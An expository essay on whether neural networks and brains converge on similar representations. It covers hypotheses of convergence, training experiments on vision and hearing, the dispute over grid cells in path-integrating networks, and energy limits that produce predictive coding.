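Huh and colleagues compared maps of which colours are similar, one based on colours that occur together in images and others based on language models. The maps were roughly alike and close to human perception. But people wrote the text the language models were trained on, so imitation could explain part of the resemblance. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

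### Overlapping worlds

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the same findings without assuming a single best model of reality. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can perceive and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but they do not see red. On this hypothesis, a system's representations depend on constraints such as its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and resources. For a neural network, the corresponding constraints are its data, architecture and training objective. Systems develop similar representations where their constraints overlap, so the hypothesis predicts partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations.

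On this view, a blurry representation can be better than a detailed one. Processing everything we see as sharply as the centre of our gaze would take a brain about ten times as large, and an animal that waited for a sharp image of an approaching predator might be killed before it could react.

Bosch and colleagues argue that if there were a single best model of reality, every difference between systems would be a random error or a sign of unfinished learning. But many differences look systematic and useful. For example, mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light-sensitive cells where humans have three, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. These examples are weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues than Bosch and colleagues suggest, because Huh and colleagues already expect systems with different information to differ. Two systems that had the same information and ample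 capacity, but still had different representations because their goals differed, would be stronger evidence.

Their point about sampling seems stronger to me than their examples from animals—

most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs that people took, sorted into categories that people named, and many have designs that the human visual system inspired. Such networks may resemble us because they share a human-centred Umwelt. Few studies have looked at networks that learn from echoes or smells, or that have an animal's limits on energy and wiring.

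One weakness of the hypothesis is that it can explain almost any mixture of similarities and differences after the fact, because any two systems share some constraints and differ in others. It makes a risky prediction only if researchers say beforehand which constraints matter. The hypothesis also allows for universal representations. Bosch and colleagues accept that sight, touch and echolocation may all lead animals to represent solid obstacles.

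### Natural and convergent abstractions

According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, minds converge on similar concepts because of how the world is structured. His standard example is the temperature of a gas. We can estimate it from any part of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner by measuring those in a distant corner. Wentworth calls a summary with these two properties a *natural latent*. If the world is full of such summaries, very different minds should find them useful.

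The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, which dates from May 2026, is more cautious. Under this hypothesis, different learners often arrive at the same concepts because they have similar data and face similar pressures, such as the need to compress information. Treating an apple as one object with a position and a speed takes far less computation than tracking its atoms, so most learners that deal with apples will probably do it. Some of these concepts may be natural in Wentworth's sense. Others may depend on the learner's design and break down when that design changes.

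Agreement between AI and human concepts can be fragile. Some image classifiers mistake a slightly altered panda for a gibbon. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to agree across several resolutions of the same image, and the changes needed to fool them then began to make sense to people. For example, an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. The added constraint had moved the classifiers' concepts closer to ours. It is harder to say whether abstract concepts such as goodness are equally fragile.

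The four hypotheses lead to different expectations about, for example, two robots that handle fruit, one with a camera and one with sonar. If Huh and colleagues are right, the robots' representations of apples should become more alike as both learn more tasks, except where one robot lacks information, such as colour. If Wentworth is right, both should form the concept of a solid object, however different their designs are. Bosch and colleagues would expect lasting differences if one robot sorts apples for sale and the other presses them for juice, because each needs to notice different things. If the convergent abstraction hypothesis is right, the robots may agree about ordinary apples but not about wax ones or apples altered to deceive one of them.

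### What experiments have to settle

A theorem can show that similarity follows from certain conditions, and a counterexample such as the elephant can show that the task alone does not guarantee similarity. Neither establishes whether a particular brain and network meet those conditions, or whether evolution and training will reach the solutions that are mathematically possible.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating how many units a task requires by removing units, or retraining a network with narrower layers, and seeing when performance drops. They also advise neuroscientists to use difficult, natural tasks rather than simplified ones, because a simple task may have many unrelated solutions.

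Dittrich and Kinne argue that learners come to share features that stay reliable when circumstances change. A network might recognize cows by the grass around them, but it would then need to store an exception for every cow on a beach. Suppose this shortcut takes 100 units of memory, a rule based on the cow's shape takes 400, and each new setting adds 50 units of exceptions to the shortcut. After six settings the two take the same amount of memory, and from then on the shape rule takes less. They propose testing this idea by keeping a network's data and architecture fixed while varying the changes it is exposed to in training. If they are right, networks trained with the same kinds of change that an animal experiences should resemble that animal's brain more closely, even when their accuracy is no better.

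Task difficulty can affect different kinds of similarity in opposite ways. Yamins and Nayebi report that Huang and colleagues trained networks with feedback loops from different starting points and found that harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights more different.

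## Training experiments on vision and hearing

Researchers can change a neural network's task or training data and train it again from the start. If removing one part of the task or data makes a humanlike feature disappear, networks of that design need that part to develop the feature. Researchers cannot do this with a child, for example by raising one in a world without echoes to find out how echoes shape hearing. Biologists comparing sharks with ichthyosaurs cannot rerun the animals' evolution either.

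Most of these networks learn from correct answers, such as the true position of a sound, and not from people's guesses. If such a network makes the same mistakes as people, it is unlikely to have learned them by imitation.

### Edge detectors in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in this area in cats and found that many responded best to an edge or bar at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field.

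In the simplest of these cells, light in one strip of that area increases firing and light in the strip beside it reduces firing. Suppose the cell subtracts the average brightness of the second strip from that of the first. A uniform surface with a brightness of 5 gives 5 − 5 = 0. An edge between the strips, with a brightness of 8 in the first and 2 in the second, gives 8 − 2 = 6. If the edge turns by 90 degrees, each strip is half bright and half dark, and the result is 0 again. Neuroscientists often describe this arrangement of strips with a *Gabor function*, a set of stripes that fades out in every direction.

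Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, showed that a simple objective can produce such patterns. Their program described small patches of nature photographs as sums of *features*, each of which is a pattern of light and dark. It minimized

E = Σₓ [ *I*(*x*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ(*x*) ]² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

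Here *I*(*x*) is the patch's brightness at point *x*, *φ*ᵢ is the *i*th feature, and *a*ᵢ is the feature's activity, or how strongly the program uses it. The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second penalizes activity, which resembles penalizing energy use, and *λ* sets its weight. For each patch, the program found the best activities for its current features, then adjusted the features slightly to reduce *E*. It repeated this over many patches.

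The reconstruction error alone doesn't determine the features, because many different sets of patterns can rebuild every patch exactly. The penalty narrows the choice. One penalty that Olshausen and Field tried was the absolute value of the activity. With this choice, one feature with an activity of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while four features with activities of 0.5 give a penalty of 2, although the squares of the activities add up to 1 in both cases. The penalty therefore pushes the program toward a *sparse* code, in which only a few features are active at a time.

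The features that allow a sparse code depend on the images. Much of a photograph consists of fairly even surfaces, separated by contours where the brightness changes sharply. A single feature shaped like a short piece of contour can represent most of such a change. If the features were dots, the program would need one for each point along the contour. If they were waves across the whole patch, it would need many of them to build the sharp change and cancel one another everywhere else. The contour-shaped feature has an orientation because contours usually continue in one direction for some distance. It is local because a contour in one corner of a patch is little help in predicting what is in the opposite corner.

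Olshausen and Field also gave the program artificial images. It learned dots from images of scattered dots, and when the images combined a few overlapping striped patterns, it learned those patterns. So the penalty produces edge detectors only with suitable images, but such images aren't enough on their own. Principal component analysis, a standard method that reconstructs images with as few features as possible but doesn't require sparse activity, produces patterns that spread across the whole patch.

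### The same filters in a classifier

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), learned to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Its loss did not reward reconstructing images or keeping activity sparse, but its first layer still developed many striped, oriented filters, along with blobs of colour. Yamins and Nayebi cite these filters as an especially striking similarity to the visual cortex, and their theorems partly aim to explain why such units appear.

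AlexNet's design partly determined the result. Each filter in the first layer covered only 11 by 11 pixels, so it had to be local. The network's units also could not output negative numbers, and its training favoured small weights. Whittington and Dorrell argue that such constraints help make single units resemble neurons. The filters' orientation is better evidence of convergence than their small size, because the design did not specify an angle.

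Edge filters therefore do not depend on one particular objective. *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System* reports Gabor-like patterns in the lower layers of a model that was also trained on natural scenes, but with yet another objective. Because edge filters appear under different objectives, they are one of the strongest cases for the shared-constraint argument. For the same reason, finding them in a network suggests that it learned from images with contours but reveals little about what it uses those images for.

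### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal

People notice a slight tilt more easily when a line is nearly vertical or horizontal than when it is diagonal, which is called the *oblique effect*. *Emergence of probabilistic representation in the neural network of primary visual cortex* reports that, during development, the primary visual cortex comes to represent vertical and horizontal edges more than diagonal ones, matching how often they occur in photographs.

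*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found the same bias in three image classifiers of different designs. The researchers measured how much each layer's activity changed when a striped pattern turned slightly, and the change was largest near vertical and horizontal. Networks with random weights did not have this bias. When the researchers rotated all the training images by 45 degrees, the networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal lines.

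But the bias did not rotate completely. Some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal orientations remained, which the researchers traced partly to how some networks sample the image on a rectangular grid. The retina has no such grid, so part of the resemblance to human vision had a cause that humans do not share. Without the rotated images, the researchers might have attributed the whole bias to the photographs.

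Colour was a cleaner test because a rectangular grid should not favour any hue. A network trained on ordinary photographs was more sensitive to the hues common in them. When the researchers shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel, the peaks in sensitivity shifted too.

Benjamin and colleagues propose that gradual learning is enough to produce such biases, because gradient descent learns common features first. The usual explanation is that a brain with noisy neurons and limited energy does best to devote its resources to common inputs, but the trained networks had no internal noise and had more units in their layers than there were pixels in the image.

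They show this mathematically for a network that only has to reproduce its input. The perfect solution is to copy everything without bias. But the network learns each pattern of variation in the images at a rate proportional to the pattern's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Whenever training stops, the network is more sensitive to the patterns that vary most. So a person and a network could share this bias even if only one of them had limited resources, provided that both learned gradually from similar images.

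### A world without echoes

We locate sounds partly by small differences in timing and loudness between the two ears. The folds of the outer ear also change a sound in ways that depend on its direction, which helps us tell how high up its source is. Echoes make the task harder because they arrive from directions other than the source's.

Francl and McDermott (2022), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, gave networks simulated human ears and trained them to locate natural sounds in virtual rooms with echoes and background noise. They tried about 1,500 designs and kept the ten that seemed best suited to the task, according to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?* They did not fit the networks to data on human hearing.

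The ten networks reproduced many features of human hearing. When two loudspeakers in different places play a click a few thousandths of a second apart, people hear one click, coming from the speaker that played first. The networks also showed this *precedence effect*, locating the sound at the first speaker. When the researchers replaced the simulated ears with another person's, the networks could still tell left from right but mostly lost the ability to judge how high a sound was in space. People have the same trouble when moulds change the shape of their ears.

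Francl and McDermott then trained the networks again in three unnatural environments. Networks trained without echoes no longer showed the precedence effect. Those trained without background noise differed most from people in how much a wider range of frequencies helped them locate sounds. Those trained only on sounds with a narrow band of frequencies differed most from people in the test with another person's ears, presumably because they had not learned to use the folds of the ear to judge how high a sound's source was.

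The precedence effect was almost unchanged in the two worlds that had echoes. If unnatural training had simply damaged the networks, the effect should have weakened in all three worlds. The result supports an old hypothesis that the precedence effect is an adaptation to echoes. The networks from all three worlds were also worse at locating sounds recorded in a real conference room.

### Pitch, ears and environments

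A string that vibrates 200 times a second also produces weaker vibrations at 400, 600 and 800 times a second, and so on. All of these vibrations are its *harmonics*, and the lowest, at 200, is the *fundamental*. People judge pitch more precisely when a sound contains low-numbered harmonics. They also hear the pitch of the fundamental even when it is missing, since the other harmonics together still repeat 200 times a second.

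Many researchers attributed the advantage of low harmonics to the ear, which separates them better than high ones. In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) tested this by changing the simulated ear and the sound environment separately. They trained 400 network designs to identify the fundamental frequency in short clips of speech and musical instruments, with a detailed simulation of the auditory nerve providing the input. In four of five classic listening experiments, the networks that did better on the training task also behaved more like people.

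Making the simulated ear's frequency filters twice as broad or twice as narrow had little effect on the advantage of low harmonics, but changing the training sounds reversed it. Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. Networks trained instead on artificial tones with the opposite balance judged pitch well from high harmonics and poorly from low ones, and their results had a correlation of −0.98 with those of people. Networks trained without background noise also had more trouble recovering a missing fundamental.

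The simulated ear also affected how humanlike the networks were. Networks whose simulated nerve signals had less precise timing judged pitch less accurately and less like people. Networks that had no simulated ear and learned their own filters from raw sound were less humanlike in two of the five experiments, and their filters differed from the ear's. Saddler and colleagues suggest that the ear evolved to serve many kinds of hearing, so learning to judge pitch alone would not produce one like it. An AI system that learns pitch from a microphone may therefore lack some human quirks even if it learns from the same speech and music.

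### Upside-down faces

People are much worse at recognizing upside-down faces than upright ones, and the difference is usually smaller for other objects. Psychologists have often taken this *inversion effect* as a sign that the mind processes faces in a special way.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* that networks trained to recognize faces show the inversion effect, doing worse on upside-down faces than on upright ones. A network trained on cars was likewise worse at upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces were better at those than at upright ones. According to a summary in Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations*, Dobs's results show that networks need both experience with faces and training to identify individuals.

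Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks on different numbers of pictures of upright White adults, from 2 to 300,000. They then tested whether each network could tell if two new pictures showed the same person. The score was the probability that a network would rate a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair, so guessing would score 0.5. With fewer than ten training pictures, the networks did equally well on upright and upside-down faces. With hundreds, they scored 0.018 higher on upright faces, and with tens of thousands, 0.18 higher. This gap grew almost entirely because the networks got better at recognizing upright faces, as also happens in children. The networks became better at White faces than at Asian faces in a similar way.

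Guy and colleagues conclude that experience is enough to produce these effects in networks, but they don't conclude that it is the only cause in people. Newborns already prefer to look at upright faces. Duchaine and colleagues studied a man whose head has been upside down since birth and who lacks the usual advantage in recognizing upright faces. They attribute upright face perception to both experience and evolved mechanisms. A training experiment can show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect in a network, but evolution may have given people a second cause of the same effect.

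### Attention and confidence

Researchers have since applied the method to other quirks, such as people's tendency to see faces in clouds or electrical sockets. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that networks came to represent these face-like objects in a humanlike way when their training included sorting objects into categories. This suggests that the illusion is a side effect of having to recognize both faces and objects.

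Other experiments concern attention and confidence. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, trained a network to pick out one speaker's words from a mixture of voices, and used it to explain why people can do this in some conditions but not in others. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025) describes networks that give a probability for each possible direction of a sound instead of a single answer. The networks' uncertainty resembled people's confidence. Attention and confidence go beyond perceiving edges and pitch, but the networks were still trained on perceptual tasks with correct answers.

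### When a quirk should transfer

These experiments support a conditional version of the shared-constraint argument. If a task and the statistics of its inputs produce a perceptual quirk in people, another system that learns the same task from similar inputs will probably have the quirk too, provided its senses and design allow it. For example, a household robot that learns to locate voices in furnished rooms will probably give more weight to the first sound to arrive. Nothing in echo-free recordings would train a robot to do this. Similarly, a passport gate trained on upright portraits should be worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, but a photo-sorting program trained on faces at every angle should not.

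To extend the argument to a bias in judgment, we would have to identify the task and inputs that produce the bias in people, and then check whether the AI system learned from anything similar.

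## Training experiments on navigation

*Path integration* means keeping track of one's position from one's own movements. Someone who takes three steps east and four steps north in the dark can work out that they are five steps from where they started. Many animals can do this too. Some networks trained on path integration developed grid-like codes for position, which is the best-known match between networks and brains after edge detectors. Researchers disagree much more about this match than about edge detectors, because most networks that learn the task don't develop grid-like codes.

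### The grid code

A *place cell*, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in one particular place, or sometimes in any of several. In 2005 neuroscientists described *grid cells* in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex of rats. Each fires in many places, and these *firing fields* form a hexagonal lattice, in which every field has six equally distant neighbours. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review two decades of theories about these cells and list four features that a theory should explain:

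- Each cell's firing fields form a hexagonal lattice.
- The cells belong to groups called *modules*. All cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted but not rotated, and the shifted copies together cover the whole floor.
- An animal has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.
- Some cells in a nearby layer of the cortex fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal faces a certain way.

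A corridor with positions numbered 0 to 14 shows why shifted copies are useful. Suppose module A has three cells, each firing at every third position, and module B has five cells, each firing at every fifth. At position 7 the active cells are A1 and B2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. No other position has this pair. Eight cells can therefore distinguish 15 positions, and a third module of seven cells would extend the range to 105.

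The code is also easy to update. Anywhere in the corridor, one step forward activates the next cell in each module, so A1 and B2 are followed by A2 and B3, the pair for position 8. If each cell instead fired at several irregular positions, every position could still have its own combination of cells, but the brain would have to learn separately which combination comes after each one.

In the leading model of the brain's circuit, this step is carried out by grid cells that are also tuned to heading. Each ordinary grid cell excites heading-tuned cells with the same lattice, and each of those excites a grid cell whose lattice is shifted in the direction of its heading. When the animal moves east, the cells tuned to east are more active and shift the grid cells' activity east. Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections between the two groups of cells and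 found this shifted pattern. Gil and colleagues disrupted the grid cells of mice while leaving other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

### Networks with grids

To train a network on path integration, researchers simulate an animal wandering around a box. The network receives the animal's speed and direction at each moment and must output the animal's position. It is usually a *recurrent* network, which feeds its activity back into itself at the next moment and can therefore keep a running estimate. The researchers also choose a *readout*, the form in which the network outputs the position, such as a pair of coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells.

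In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 units to output coordinates. Some units developed firing fields on a regular lattice, while others fired along a wall or in parallel bands. Neuroscientists have found cells of all these types in the entorhinal cortex. The wall units appeared before the lattice units, as the corresponding cells do in young rats.

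However, the shape of the grid depended on the shape of the box. Networks trained in square boxes tended to develop rectangular grids, whereas rats often have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei point out that those rats had presumably explored spaces of other shapes, and suggest testing rats raised in a single square box. Grids also appeared only when training penalized activity, as Olshausen and Field's program did for images, and the network had to remember its position despite internal noise.

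In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger system that learned to navigate. These units depended on *dropout*, which switches off units at random during training. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later argued that the units were no more grid-like than filtered noise. Blurring a random pattern of dots leaves fairly evenly spaced blobs, so some blurred patterns will look like grids by chance.

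Sorscher's group obtained clearer grids and offered a mathematical explanation, first in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and then in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). The units in their networks could not have negative activity, and the readout consisted of simulated place cells. Each place cell was most active at the centre of its firing field and suppressed in a ring around it, the result of subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one.

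This shape favours one spacing. Any map of activity is a sum of ripples, some coarse and some fine. If the two bumps have equal volume, the strength of the ripples in their difference is proportional to

*S*(*k*) = exp(−*σ*₁²*k*²/2) − exp(−*σ*₂²*k*²/2)

where *k* is the fineness of the ripple, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the widths of the narrow and the broad bump. With widths of 1 and 2, the strength is 0 for a uniform map (*k* = 0), 0.47 at *k* = 1 and 0.01 at *k* = 3, so ripples of intermediate fineness dominate. For a single narrow bump the values are 1, 0.61 and 0.01, with no peak in the middle. A network trained on the subtracted bumps therefore does best to represent the dominant spacing. If activity can't be negative, the best pattern combines ripples in three directions, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

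Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, made the boldest claim for convergence. They found grid-like patterns even in a memoryless network that estimated location from single images. But their path-integrating network formed hexagonal grids only when trained in small, restricted steps, and faster training produced four-sided grids.

### Eleven thousand networks

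In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the claim that training on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide, varying the design, training method, readout and other settings. They counted a network as having solved the task if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal regularity.

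Nearly 90% of the networks learned to track their position accurately, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Roughly 9,000 networks therefore solved the task without any grid-like units.

Whether grids appeared depended largely on the readout. Networks did not develop grids when they output coordinates, when they output a distance and an angle, or when they used place cells shaped like simple bumps. Grids appeared regularly only with one version of Sorscher's subtracted bumps. The papers from Sorscher's group described two bumps of equal height, but the group's code scaled them to have equal volume. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, they got no grids. With equal heights, the broad bump has more volume than the narrow one, so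 the coarsest ripples no longer cancel out and the intermediate spacing no longer dominates.

Even the successful readout was sensitive to small changes. Place cells with fields 12 centimetres wide worked well, but Schaeffer and colleagues got grids much less often with widths of 11 or 13 centimetres. They also did 1,086 runs with other subtracted bumps for which the theory allowed grids. Only one of these runs did at least as well as the standard readout, and two others with the same settings but different random starting points failed.

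Unlike the cells in this readout, real place cells vary in width, many have several fields, and they have no ring of suppression. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells varied widths and several fields, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared. The networks with grids almost always had only one module, and the researchers' choice of place cell width set its spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers had in effect built the grids into the target, and would probably never have predicted grid cells from path integration if they hadn't already known about them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told the McGovern Institute that such "postdiction" is weaker than prediction because networks have many adjustable settings.

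The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it is not the probability that a path-integrating system will have grids. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a broader search might have found grids even less often. But the settings they list include a penalty on large weights but not the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei had needed. This may explain why networks that output coordinates developed grids in Cueva and Wei's study but not in this one.

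### The reply

Sorscher's group replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which examines the critics' analysis and simulations using the group's earlier theory. That theory predicts grids only under certain conditions, so many of the networks without grids are not evidence against it.

The critics published two more papers in 2023. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* argues that networks trained to path-integrate almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers insert them by other means. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* compares two of the theory's assumptions about place cells with data from real place cells and finds both unlikely to be true.

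Sensitivity to settings does not refute a theory of the brain because, as Dorrell and Whittington point out, the brain could use the settings that work. It is a bigger problem for the shared-constraint argument, which requires the task to have few solutions. The more serious objection to the theory itself is that it requires a kind of place cell that neuroscientists have not observed.

The training method seems to matter less than the readout. In *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024) used a method more plausible for a brain, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the units it joins. Their networks still developed hexagonal grids, though the study used the same subtracted bumps as Sorscher's group.

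### Three ingredients

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration helps produce grids, but only when combined with a suitable position code and biological constraints such as limited, non-negative activity. Networks that only have to encode position can develop hexagonal lattices, given the right readout. But these lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, a pattern neuroscientists have not seen in animals. When the networks also have to path-integrate, the lattices line up. This fits the corridor example, in which shifted copies made updating easy. Shifted copies are a wasteful way to encode position alone, because if one cell in a module can't distinguish two positions, neither can the others.

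Whether a code benefits from having several modules depends on how other cells read it. Suppose a cell should respond only at position 7 in the corridor, where A1 and B2 are both active. If it just adds up its inputs, it will also respond at half strength at position 1, where A1 is active, and at position 12, where B2 is. It needs a nonlinear step to respond only to the combination. A training objective based on simple addition therefore gives no advantage to a code with several modules.

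Dorrell and colleagues had earlier proposed an objective that penalizes similar activity at different positions in proportion to exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the difference between the two patterns of activity and *σ* sets the scale. Increasing *d* from *σ* to 2*σ* reduces this quantity from 0.61 to 0.14, but increasing it from 3*σ* to 4*σ* only reduces it from 0.011 to 0.0003. Training therefore concentrates on positions that are still easy to confuse.

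Dorrell and Whittington then calculated the best code for a system with few neurons and no negative activity:

| | Objective assumes simple addition | Objective allows for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells | Cells with several irregular fields |
| Path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases. So path integration favours grids only when neurons are scarce relative to the space they have to cover. This fits the contravariance principle, since tracking a position in a small box is easy for a network with more units than it needs. Schaeffer and colleagues also concluded that path integration alone is not constraining enough, and suggested adding demands such as a very large range and the ability to correct errors.

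Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, one from Dorrell's team and one from Schaeffer's. Both use the objective that Dorrell's team proposed. So the critics have also added constraints to path integration and trained a network that develops grids without simulated place cells as its target.

### Band cells

No trained network yet has all four features of the grid code. Both models with several modules use a different set of connection weights for each movement, so they can't show how cells with both grid and heading tuning would update the position. Standard recurrent networks receive movement as an ordinary input, but researchers have not found such cells updating the position in these networks either.

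*Band cells*, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, seem to do the path integration instead. Dorrell and Whittington report that two groups, Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues, found that standard networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. In Chu and colleagues' explanation, the network splits movement into two directions and tracks each separately, as a person might count steps east and steps north. For each direction, activity moves through a group of band cells as the animal advances and starts again after each stripe. The network then combines the bands into a hexagonal grid because the training objective rewards that pattern.

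A grid cell in such a network may have the same firing map as one in a mouse, but disrupting the mouse's grid cells impairs its path integration, while the network can still do path integration without its grid cells. The difference may not be absolute, since Krupic and colleagues reported band-like cells in rats too. Cueva and Wei note, however, that the bands were less clear in rats than in their networks. Dorrell and Whittington regard the discrepancy as unresolved.

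### Grids from predicting sensations

A newer model avoids the dispute over readouts because the network is never given its position. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what an animal would sense next. Its inputs were noisy, partly hidden sensations and the animal's speed and turns. Half the units received no outside input. The network was also constrained by *Dale's law*, a biological rule that each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all.

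The trained network had 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like ones. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units among those with no outside input fell to 3. When each unit could also learn a fixed offset, which can reduce activity without inhibition from other units, none met the standard criterion for a grid cell. Removing movement information did not eliminate the grids, probably because the animal's movement can be inferred from successive sensations.

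Grid-like units appeared less reliably than place-like units. Across ten random starting points, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19) and 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5). Their threshold for a grid-like unit was a score of 0.3, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required 0.8. Wang and colleagues' network also had only one module.

Still, the model reproduces some findings that were not part of its training objective. Place cells appear before grid cells, as in young rats, and the grids break up when the simulated animal enters a maze of narrow corridors. Rats' grids had broken up in the same way in an earlier experiment, but its reported results did not cover place cells. Wang and colleagues predict that place cells would keep their locations in the maze. Harris considers this kind of prediction more informative than reproducing a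 known result.

### From rats to robots

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that different objectives can lead to the same solution, and that one objective can have several solutions. Grid cells illustrate both points. Networks can develop them by learning either path integration or sensory prediction, and thousands of networks learned path integration without them. We therefore can't infer which task produced a network's grid cells, or predict from the task alone whether a network will develop them.

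As with edges, broader predictions are safer. A delivery robot that tracks its position by measuring how its wheels turn must represent that position somehow. We would have reason to expect a grid only if the robot also had few units for a large area and the other constraints that favour grids. Even if its engineers found a grid, they would have to switch off the units that form it to learn whether the robot uses them to find its way.

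## Training experiments that add biological limits

Some path-integrating networks developed grids only when training penalized activity, which resembles a limit on energy. Brains work under many other limits, and researchers can add some of them to a network's training to see what changes.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths argues that three limits shape human intelligence. People have limited time because they must learn everything they need within one life, limited computation because each person has only one brain, and limited communication because nobody can copy what one brain has learned directly into another. Griffiths uses these limits to explain why people learn from few examples, break problems into parts, and build on the discoveries of earlier generations.

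AI systems face looser limits than humans do on experience, computation and communication. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Developers can give a program more chips. Once one robot has learned to open a door, they can copy its weights to a thousand others. If human intelligence is a response to human limits, we should expect systems without those limits to solve problems differently.

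The reverse of the shared-constraint argument, that different limits lead to different solutions, isn't conclusive either. Networks develop edge detectors under several different objectives, so systems with different limits can still arrive at similar solutions. We have to ask what each limit contributes.

### Energy

Neurons use energy when they fire and when they signal one another. This may explain *predictive coding*, a theory that the brain predicts its sensory input, suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, and mainly processes the rest. In the usual version, some neurons carry predictions and others carry prediction errors.

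Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether an energy limit could produce this arrangement. They showed recurrent networks sequences of handwritten digits in numerical order, such as 7, 8, 9, 0, 1. Each of a network's 784 units received the brightness of one pixel, *x*, and a total signal from the other units, *p*. The networks did not have to name the digits or report which came next. Training only minimized the average of

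|*p* + *x*|

over all units and moments. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8. If the other units send −0.8, the two cancel out and the cost is 0. If they send −5, the unit is also silent, but the cost is 4.2. The cheapest strategy is therefore to send each unit the exact negative of what it is about to receive, and this requires a good guess about the next digit.

The trained networks averaged about 17 units that carried predictions and 552 that responded to surprises. When the researchers switched off the prediction units, the networks' predictions no longer improved as a sequence went on. Switching off the same number of other units had little effect. When they repeated the experiment with small colour photographs and larger networks, switching off the prediction units had a similar effect, although these networks had fewer than two such units on average.

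Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing this measure of energy is equivalent to predicting the input with its sign reversed, so it is unsurprising that the networks learned to predict. The division of labour between units is more informative, because the objective did not require it. The results also depended on how energy was defined. Networks that minimized only their units' output silenced the units with strong, imprecise inhibition, and used more energy overall once the signals between units were counted.

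*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) describes a harder version of the experiment, with simulated eye movements. Our eyes jump about three times a second, yet the world seems to stay still. The network received a series of small patches from a photograph and, before each new patch, the direction and distance of the next jump. It learned to suppress each upcoming patch. To do so, it computed its position in the photograph, although the only position information it received was each movement relative to the last position. When the researchers switched off 22 of its 4,096 units, chosen because they encoded this position, the network suppressed the patch it had just received instead of the next one.

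In this experiment, the energy limit produced this brain-like code for position. Networks of the same design did not develop it when they were trained on two more familiar objectives, labeling objects and recognizing patches from the same scene.

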